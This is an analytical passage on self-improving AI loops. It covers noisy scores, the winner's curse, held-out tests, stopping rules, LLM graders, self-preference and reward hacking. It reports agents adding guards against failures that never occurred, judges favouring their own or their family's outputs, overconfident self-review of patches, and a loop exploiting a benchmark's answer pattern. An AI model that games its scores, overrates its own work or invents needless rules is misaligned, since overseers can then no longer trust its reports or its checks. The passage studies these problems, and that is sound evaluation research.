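Prompts are the easiest to read, although their effects can be surprising, as the ignored rule about empty changes shows. A programmer can read a workflow in a few minutes. Weights are the hardest to read. After a round of Multi-Agent Evolve, a person can test the new model but cannot tell from the update itself that, for example, the Judge has become more lenient towards long answers. Restoring a saved copy is easy, but there is no simple way to remove only that habit.

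Agent code can be read line by line, as a prompt can, but it gets harder to understand as the lines accumulate. Srikanth and colleagues describe their improved agents as complex and hard to interpret, and they do not know which components produce the gains and which are left over from earlier steps. A reviewer approving each of the seven rewrites would have seen a plausible idea every time, including the rule that never changed a choice.

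Good records help with both problems. *EPOCH* (Liu, Li and Srikanth, 2026) proposes a protocol that separates planning, implementation and evaluation in every round and tracks each round's changes to prompts, code and settings. With such a log, a developer who discovers a fault in June can trace it to a change in March and restore the version before it. But if the fault was an incorrect refund limit, restoring the system doesn't reverse the three months of refunds already issued.

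## How performance is measured and how much of a gain is noise

A change log records what a loop kept. Whether the loop was right to keep it depends on the scores, and a score is only an estimate. If an agent passes 32 of 47 test cases, it scores 68 percent, but nobody runs an agent for the sake of those 47 cases. The managers want to know how often it would pass on all the cases it will meet in use. In notation adapted from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*:

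$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}[s(A, W)], \qquad \hat{V}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(A, W_i)$$

Here $s(A, W)$ is the score of system $A$ on case $W$, $V$ is the average score over all the cases the system could face, and $\hat{V}$ is the average score over the $n$ cases in the test.

The two can differ because of luck or because of a fault. Luck affects which cases end up in the test and whether an agent that solves a problem three times out of four solves it on a given run. More cases and more repeats shrink the error from luck, but they don't shrink the error from a fault, such as a test that marks wrong answers as right. Even a perfect measurement of $V$ gives only the average score, which at the support desk leaves out the cost of refunds.

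### Where scores come from

| Source | Cost | What it can cover | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | Expensive to write, cheap to rerun | Work with a checkable result, such as code | A faulty test gives the same wrong verdict every time |
| Outcome in the world | Slow, and real people meet the bad versions | Anything that leaves a trace, such as a booking | Few results, with many other causes |
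| Rating by a model | One or more model calls per case | Almost anything in writing | Consistent leanings |
| Agent's own report | Almost nothing | Anything, including trouble that no log records | Claims about things that did not happen |

Executable tests are the most dependable of the four for a loop, but they still need maintenance. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks that researchers often use to test agents. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's latest revision repaired 28 of them because outside software had changed, the resource limits were wrong or the instructions did not match the tests. Tests can also check the wrong thing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions a robotics study in which changes to a skill repeatedly passed their tests, but the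 robot never succeeded at its actual task.

Wang and colleagues also show how much worse an agent's own judgement can be than tests at choosing its best attempt. Three models made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. A single attempt scored about 68 on average. The average rose to 72.3 when each model picked its own best attempt, and to 82.0 when test results determined the choice. The final scores came from the same tests, so 82.0 is the most that any method of choosing could get from those attempts, and the models' own choices achieved less than a third of the possible gain.

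Ratings by a separate model also have problems, such as the 108 false flags at NVIDIA. An agent's report on itself is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Shah and Kathrotia describe systems in which the agent reviews a failed run and names the tool or instruction that hindered it, and a verifier keeps only the claims supported by concrete evidence. This can reveal a clumsy tool that wouldn't show up in a pass-or-fail record.

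### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose the true pass rate is 68 percent and the test has 47 cases. The standard error is

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{47}} \approx 0.068$$

or 6.8 points. Now the tuner writes ten new prompts that are all exactly as good as the present one, and the loop scores each on its own fresh 47 cases. Every score is 68 plus some error. The loop keeps the highest score, so it keeps the largest error. For ten independent draws from a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean:

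$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] - p \approx 1.54 \times 6.8 \approx 10.5 \text{ points}$$

The winning candidate will score about 78.5 percent on average, although nothing has improved, and will fall back to about 68 percent on new cases. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The expected inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 standard errors for four to 1.77 for sixteen. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

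If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the spread of their true pass rates, measured as a standard deviation. The real share of the lead is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

If the candidates' true scores had a spread of 3.4 points, half the standard error, the winner would lead the average candidate by 11.7 points, of which 2.3, or one fifth, would be real. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 cases, the real share ranged from 1 to 51 percent.

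### Scoring every candidate on the same cases

Most loops run all the candidates on the same cases, and this helps. If the 47 cases happen to be hard, every candidate scores lower, and the shared error cancels when the loop compares them. Only the cases on which two candidates get different results can separate them. If two equally good candidates disagree on a share $q$ of the cases, each one's own error is

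$$e_{\text{own}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

With disagreement on 10 percent of the cases, this is about 3.3 points, and the best of ten appears 5.0 points better than it is, instead of 10.5. Independent scoring corresponds to disagreement on 43.5 percent. The 10 percent figure is fairly realistic, since the rewrites in Hu and Tang's runs changed the result on roughly 3 to 20 percent of cases. The shared error still affects the winner's absolute score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

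The acceptance rule adds another bias when most proposals are bad, as they seem to be. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but that only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. If a change lowers the true score by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5, the change will still look like an improvement about 16 percent of the time, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points in those cases. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that the only edit one optimiser accepted had raised the score used for selection by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2.

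### Held-out tests and harness evolution

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in proposing or choosing the changes. The winner's luck on the old cases does not carry over to the new ones, so a single held-out score is not biased upwards. The four outside benchmarks for AIDE² were held out, but its private scores were not fully held out because the outer loop used them for selection.

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work on automatic harness improvement lacked both this separation and a fair comparison with simply trying again. They gave each method five attempts or rounds on Terminal-Bench. With one attempt per task, the best rewritten harness scored 69.7 and the original scored 67.6. When a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts or rounds solved it, evolving the harness scored 79.0 and retrying with the original scored 82.0. Most of the apparent benefit of evolving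 the harness therefore came from having more attempts.

A support desk cannot retry with an answer key, because live customer requests do not come with one. It needs a harness that works better on new cases. To test for this, Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to rewrite the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score across three models was 63.2 both before and after rewriting. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

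This is a poor result for the method, but not quite as bad as it looks. With ten tasks and a pass rate near 63 percent, the standard error is about 15 points, so the choice among five harnesses was close to random. A final test on 34 tasks could easily miss a true gain of a few points. Five rounds is also few compared with AIDE²'s 99 proposals.

The same researchers found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. When the agent could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, with the same limit on actions. Games give detailed feedback, and these were hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. But the agent built a separate harness for each game, so the scores do not measure whether a harness built for one game would help with another.

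A held-out test also does not show whether the loop would succeed a second time. The best single result in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system for detecting faked medical images, was 87.0, but the same configuration averaged 79.3 over three runs with different random seeds, which was statistically indistinguishable from no learning. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that, among 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60 percent report results on tasks not used for selection, but only 22 percent test two or more reruns of the full loop.

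### How a held-out set wears out

Accept decisions alone can reveal the answers to a held-out test. In one hypothetical case, the test has 47 yes-or-no questions, and the loop sees only whether each change was accepted, never the questions or the scores. An agent that knows nothing about the subject guesses every answer, then flips one answer at a time and keeps each flip that is accepted. After 47 trials it has a perfect score without having learned anything about the subject.

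Real loops are probably less crude than this, but any loop that builds new proposals on old winners has the same tendency. Sun and colleagues separate three causes of false acceptance. The first is that choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, and the second is that testing over many rounds creates more chances for a lucky result. Both would happen even with fresh cases every time. The third is reusing the same cases, which makes later candidates depend on earlier results, whereas ordinary corrections for multiple tests assume no such dependence.

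Hu and Tang measured how much a loop overstates its score when it reuses the same selection questions. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept whichever scored best on a fixed selection set. The researchers then scored the final instruction on 600 other questions. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 questions, its validation scores gave a gain of 38.8 points on a question-classification task, but the real gain was 19.2.

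Reusing the same cases may also make a loop less likely to replace its current version. If that version won partly by luck, it keeps its inflated score as long as the cases stay the same, and a challenger has to beat that score. This would block some bad changes and some small real improvements. Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

A loop with thousands of test cases is probably fairly safe from overfitting, but a loop with 47 isn't. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, most of them with between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. They found little overfitting in ordinary use, and agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. Serious overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the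 agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Under those conditions, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

The easiest way to correct a misleading progress report is to test on a second set of cases that the loop never uses. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such questions. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

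### Stricter acceptance rules

Another remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the new version in every case where the two versions disagree. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening when the change is worthless. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless changes could still accept up to five on average.

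However, good changes also need a lot of evidence under this rule. A new version that wins every disagreement reaches 20 only after eight wins. In the example above, the versions disagree on about five of the 47 cases, so a typical change could not pass.

In Shawn's tests with no real improvement to find, the usual rule of keeping any change that scores higher accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. Under the usual rule, the weakest agent ended 4.9 points worse. But Hu and Tang found no such decline in their pre-registered runs, and none of the stricter rules they tested produced better final agents than the usual one.

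Sun and colleagues' rule, REUSE, also sets a stricter threshold for accepting changes as the run goes on, and tells the proposer only whether each change was accepted. On a machine-learning task with 2,000 test examples, REUSE accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, while keeping whichever version scored highest accepted 75, nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted. The final systems improved by almost the same amount, 7.02 and 7.04 points. The benefit of REUSE was a much shorter list of changes for anyone who has to read them, 3.2 per run instead of 13.

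### When to stop

Most loops run until the budget is gone. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a stopping rule that uses results the loop already has. In each round, every validation case gives a result $X$, which is +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old one does and 0 if they agree. The rule bets that progress has ended:

$$\text{stake} \leftarrow \text{stake} \times \left[1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)\right]$$

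Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth another round, set at one point (0.01), and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, at most one half. The stake rises when the new version does worse on a case and falls when it does better. A tie raises it slightly, because a gain of zero is below $\varepsilon$.

Early successes would ruin a bettor who started in round 1, so the procedure adds a new bettor every round. The loop stops when any bettor turns a stake of 1 into 20. The procedure then estimates that progress ended in the round when the richest bettor started, and returns the version from just before that round.

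Yin and colleagues ran this on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, using a loop that edited a document of instructions for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a budget of 40 rounds and 200 validation questions. At the largest bet, 200 ties multiply a stake by about 2.7, so about three flat rounds are enough to stop. The alarm came in round 4, and the procedure estimated that the turning point was round 2 and returned the version from round 1. On 1,400 unseen questions, that version scored 82.43 percent and the version from the full run scored 82.00, up from 77.21 at the start. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −1.10 to 1.96 points, so the other 39 rounds produced no detectable gain. Stopping early used 91.6 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

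The alarm never sounded on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5 to 70 percent over 16 rounds. On LiveMath, it stopped the loop eight rounds before an update that exploited the benchmark's answer pattern. The formal guarantee is weaker than these cases suggest. It ensures only that, while progress continues, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, half of a 40-round budget.

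A bigger problem for loops that depend on rare successes is that the rule is based on the average proposal, including the rejected ones. AIDE² once went more than 20 steps without accepting a rewrite, but most of its accepted rewrites came after that, so a rule of this kind would probably have stopped it too early. The rule suits loops like the one on SearchQA, which find most of their improvement in the first few edits.

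### Fixes for failures that never happened

Random variation can cause errors before a loop computes any score, when it diagnoses failures from its records. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a single failed run mixes one-off slips with real faults in the harness, and that an optimiser working from one failure may write a rule against a problem that doesn't exist.

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of a simple board game. A model read the records and chose which guards to add to a game-playing agent. One guard blocked a kind of illegal move that the game could not produce, so it was needed only if the researchers had planted such a move. Five models made 60 choices under each condition. When the researchers planted the illegal move, the models added the guard all 60 times. When every move was legal and the games had no notable pattern, they never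 added it. But when some of the legal games repeated a square, they added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited a violation that had not occurred.

Real board games such as chess have rules about repetition, and the models seem to have applied one here. Patterns with no such association never led to false fixes. The false fixes also disappeared when the prompt no longer presupposed failures, or when one sentence stated that the list of rules was complete. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate for models in general is very uncertain.

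No number of test cases would catch this guard, because it changes nothing and so doesn't affect the score. In a loop that accepted any change that did not lower the score and never removed one, the guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 after the fourth. Requiring a higher score kept the guard out when it was proposed alone, but in two runs it was accepted along with useful fixes.

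The rule that worked accepted a guard only if the model could cite an episode in which a real failure had occurred and the guard prevented it. It never accepted the false guard and accepted the useful fixes all 60 times. The game made this easy because a short program could determine with certainty whether a move was illegal, but a support desk has no such program for deciding whether an angry customer was treated unfairly.

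## Agents that grade themselves and agents that grade each other

A self-evaluation loop usually uses a language model to judge what a program cannot, such as whether a support desk treated an angry customer fairly. There are three ways to arrange this. The agent that answered the customer can grade its own conversations. A separate agent can grade them, using the same model with a different prompt. Or the evaluator can use information that did not come from the agent being graded, such as payment records showing whether the refund went through.

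Only the payment records add evidence. A separate grader starts fresh, which helps if the responder made a slip halfway through a long conversation. It doesn't help much if the model gets the refund policy wrong, because the grader will probably make the same mistake. A grader from another developer falls in between because it is given the same conversation but may have different weaknesses.

### Why two graders are not twice as good

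Suppose each of two graders wrongly passes 20 percent of bad replies, and a bad reply gets through only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, this happens 4 percent of the time. If they tend to fail on the same replies, the rate is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \phi \, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is each grader's error rate and $\phi$ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent graders to 1 for graders that always fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of models, which gives

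$$0.2^2 + 0.39 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.10$$

One grader lets through 200 of 1,000 bad replies, two independent graders let through 40, and two graders with this correlation let through about 100. At a correlation of 1, the second grader catches nothing the first missed, whatever role its prompt assigns. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, so two agents that share a model are probably more correlated than this.

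Kohli showed the models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A standard formula converts the correlation into the number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ is worth:

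$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

This number never exceeds $1/\phi$, or about 2.6, however large the panel is. Human annotators' errors are also correlated, but less strongly, and the corresponding figure for them was 5.8.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 67.5 percent for the average one. On two similar datasets, the vote did worse than the best model. Comparing the panel with the best model slightly understates its value, because a developer without the answers doesn't know which model is best, and a panel is a reasonable way to avoid picking a bad one. But agreement among the judges is less reliable than it seems, because they were wrong 9 percent of the time even when all nine gave the same label.

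*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for fifteen models answering legal questions. The majority vote scored 84.3 percent and the best model 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

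A panel also can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. If a panel of models agrees with an agent's report that it is careful, the agreement may reflect a shared bias rather than independent confirmation.

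### Checking an answer and producing one

The best argument for self-grading is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A hard Sudoku might take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. A model that solves such a puzzle one time in five could keep trying until it recognised a correct solution, and would then do far better without outside help.

This advantage disappears when the checker needs the same knowledge as the worker. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy will write that it is safe, and will probably approve the sentence afterwards.

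Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured what a checker adds as

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

In a hypothetical case, a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 73 percent are right, up 13 points from the model's original 60 percent. If the checker accepts 32 wrong answers instead of 20, the gain falls to 3 points, and if it accepts every answer, there is no gain.

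The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions of fact, as the argument predicts. But models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One harmless reason that self-checking helped least is that the Qwen3 models already rechecked their work in 96 percent of their solutions, so a second check could find little more.

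An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), was more pessimistic. It found that some reported gains from self-correction depended on using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 74.7 percent after two rounds of review, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 89.0. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 because it often replaced right answers with other plausible options.

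Huang and colleagues also let three copies of a model debate each other's answers. After two rounds and nine responses, the debate scored 83.0 percent, while a simple vote among nine separate attempts scored 88.2. These models are obsolete, and newer ones catch many of their mistakes as they reason. The warning about the answer key still applies to any experiment that stops the loop when its answer is correct.

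*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected an error supplied by a user or tool but missed the same error in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent, which *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes as a sign that the ability to self-correct was present but suppressed. The blind spot is the best reason to put the grading in a separate agent, even one that runs on the same model, because the work then reaches the grader as outside input.

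A separate grader is not enough for hard software tasks, however. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 changes to real code, each typically affecting several files. Another agent running on the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. It could search the code but not run the tests. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a working patch gets a higher estimate than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

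| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | Telling good from bad, ordinary review | Telling good from bad, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last two columns matter more to a self-evaluation loop than the overconfidence does. A developer can correct for a reviewer that is always 40 points too high by subtracting 40, but subtraction can't help if the reviewer gives good and bad patches nearly the same estimates. Agents that saw only the task, before anyone had written a patch, predicted success slightly better than agents that read the patch. The differences are within the noise, but they fit the idea that reading a plausible patch raises a reviewer's confidence more than its accuracy.

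Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it more cautious. Under ordinary review, 72 percent of the estimates for failed patches were 70 percent or higher, and this fell to 45 percent under the new instruction. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike. The other two models may have become better at telling good patches from bad ones, but with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance. With either instruction, a loop that accepted every patch rated at least 70 percent would have let through many failures, all of which the test suite would have caught.

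### Self-preference

A model may also prefer its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries without seeing who had written them. This kind of bias can be detected without a human judge. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55 percent of the time, the percentages add up to more than 100, so at least one model must be overrating its own summaries. In the study, the models' percentages did add up to more than 100.

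GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Some judgements were very unstable, though, with Llama 2 reversing its choice 89 percent of the time when the order of the two summaries was swapped.

Much newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the names. The bias measure compares two ranks for the same answer:

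$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

Bias here is how many places higher a model ranked its own answers than the other judges did, so ranking a strong answer highly does not count as bias if the other judges agree. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges usually did too, so its bias was only 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94, because it ranked its own answers second on average, while the others put them between fourth and fifth. Removing the grading criteria changed little, and showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias.

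The physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so these numbers do not show which judges were right. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle be detecting merits in its own answers that the seven other models miss. That seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since all eight models would have to be unusually good at judging their own work.

Models also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models and never let a judge see its own output. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than outside judges gave the same answers. Familiarity is a likely reason, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this removed 61 percent of the effect. Replacing a grader with a smaller model from the same company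 therefore does not make the grading independent.

Much of this literature faces a serious objection. Models tend to answer wrongly on questions they find hard, and they may also judge answers to those questions almost at random, so a model will often choose its own wrong answer without favouring it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies with a control for this and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. In half of the experiments, the result was no longer statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from such measurement flaws.

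This objection applies less to the medical results than to most others. Random ranking pulls every answer towards the middle of the list, so it would make a weak model look biased in its own favour. That could account for some of the bias in the two Qwen models, whose answers the judges placed near the bottom. But it would make Claude Opus 5, whose answers were at the top, look biased against itself, and it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's answers moved from the middle to second place.

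Self-preference also matters less in many loops than these studies might suggest. When a loop compares two drafts from the same model, any general preference for that model's text applies to both and cancels out. The bias becomes a problem when the loop chooses between models, or between an agent's work and a person's. At the support desk, a grader that favours its own model could vote to keep that model as the responder when a better one comes out. Shared blind spots don't cancel this way, because both drafts may contain the same mistake.

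### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

The strongest case for self-grading comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the worker, the evaluator and the optimiser that rewrites the workflow. The paper focuses on open-ended research, where outside grading is expensive or impossible. Its method, MASS, alternates between improving the workflow and training the model.

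The workflow is a written description of a team. It specifies each subagent's role, instructions and what it must report back, as well as the order in which a coordinating agent should call the subagents. On a finance task, for example, one subagent might prepare the data, another generate trading signals and a third test them on past prices. The model follows this workflow and produces a folder of code, results and a report. It then compares the folder with the best previous one, keeps the new workflow if it judges the new folder better, and uses its own criticism to write the next workflow.

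The second stage teaches the model to work this way without instructions. For each of eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, the model ran its best workflow 18 times and compared the results in pairs. Lee and colleagues then removed the workflow from the coordinator's prompt and trained the model on the top 15 runs. The trained model took over all three jobs, including evaluation, and the cycle began again.

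After two cycles, the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the original model on four open-ended benchmarks. The trained model scored none of them itself:

| Benchmark | What scored it | Original | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, scientific programs | Code that runs each program and checks the output | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench, data-science contests | Code that compares predictions with hidden data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
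| MLR-Bench, machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 out of 10 | 2.40 out of 10 |
| AstaBench, research projects | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a checklist | 0.053 | 0.067 |

The ratio makes the gains look more uniform than they are. On DSBench the score rose by only 2 percent, so nearly all of the improvement in the ratio came from writing less. The two largest score increases were on the benchmarks graded by LLM judges. Those judges came from other developers, which rules out simple self-preference, but they could still make the same errors as the model they were grading.

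The model finishing its work more often seems to explain most of those two increases. A missing paper scored zero, and after training the model delivered 50 of 60 papers on MLR-Bench, up from 31. The average score of delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the model delivered 91 of 120 reports, up from 60, and their average score also fell slightly. The later averages include tasks that the original model never finished, so they don't show that quality fell. Delivering reports more often is an improvement, but an evaluator can reward it without being able to tell good research from bad.

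On two coding benchmarks with automatic tests, scores fell slightly, from 37.5 to 35.2 percent on Terminal-Bench and from 62.6 to 61.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but these drops are small enough to be noise. The gain on MLR-Bench is also uncertain, since it is statistically significant when compared across five repeated trials (p = 0.005) but not across the twelve tasks (p = 0.23).

Lee and colleagues also tested the model on three research tasks held out of training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred its work to the original model's in 53.9 percent of judgements after one cycle and 69.9 percent after two. The model's own verdicts agreed with those of the two outside judges 73 percent of the time at first, then 91 and 93 percent. This is impressive because nobody had trained the model to evaluate, but agreement with two other language models does not make its verdicts correct.

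It is hard to tell how much of this depended on self-grading. Choosing the best 15 of 18 runs is not very selective, especially as the sixteenth went into a validation set and only two were thrown away. Most of the self-grading that mattered must have happened earlier, in the choice of workflows. Even there, a page of general instructions could already make the model do much of what the first cycle taught it to do unprompted. After one cycle, the trained model won 62 percent of judgements across eleven tasks when neither model received any advice about teamwork, but only 53.5 percent when both received the same general instructions to organise a team.

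Another experiment is more favourable to self-grading. With the original model in all three roles, the workflow search eventually produced a version that the outside judges unanimously preferred on 11 of 12 tasks. Replacing only the evaluator with the stronger GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the evaluator and the optimiser. For this kind of work, at this level of ability, the model's own judgement was good enough to make progress, and its ability to devise better workflows seems to have limited it more than its judgement did.

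Two cycles are too few to know whether this lasts. Each cycle trains the next evaluator on work that the last one chose, so if an evaluator scores confident reports slightly higher than correct ones, that bias could grow. It could also stay small or fade as the model improves. Finding out would take more cycles, each checked against results that no language model had graded.

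## When the score rises and the goal is not served

An evaluator's preference for confident reports is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). A familiar example is a university that rejects its best-qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings.

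### What makes a score hackable

Goodhart's law doesn't tell a developer which scores are safe to use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A score is hackable with respect to a goal if there are two possible versions of the system, $A$ and $B$, for which

$$\text{score}(B) > \text{score}(A) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{goal}(B) < \text{goal}(A)$$

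A loop that moves from $A$ to $B$ records progress while making things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

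The score that looked safe becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten scores 1.1 but is worth only 1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If a system can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a score is safe only if it ranks every version exactly as the goal does, or if it gives them all the same mark, which makes it useless. For a finite list of versions, imperfect but safe scores always exist, but the proof constructs them from the true goal, which the developer lacks.

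The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it guarantees only that a bad step exists, and a search may never take it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and asks for a threshold below which the true result counts as a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a reference version of the agent as that threshold, so a reasonable-looking score is hackable if the version that maximises it serves the goal worse than the reference does.

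The natural reference for a loop is the system before the loop started. By that standard, the support desk's higher refund limit is a failure only if the managers value the quicker service at less than the extra $2,400 a week. Researchers who study agents often use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any rise in the score that exploits a flaw in the evaluator and does not serve the goal, even if nothing gets worse.

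### Random error, bias and loopholes

Random error does the least harm. It inflates the winner's score, as with the best of ten prompts, and the loop wastes some effort selecting for luck. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that a higher score still goes with a higher true value on average if the true values and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve.

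That stops being true if the noise includes rare, enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the true value declines at the very highest scores, because those scores are mostly error.

A biased evaluator errs in the same direction every time, so adding test cases doesn't remove the error. A loop will keep following the bias as long as doing so raises the score. If the support desk's grader gives longer replies higher scores, the replies will get longer.

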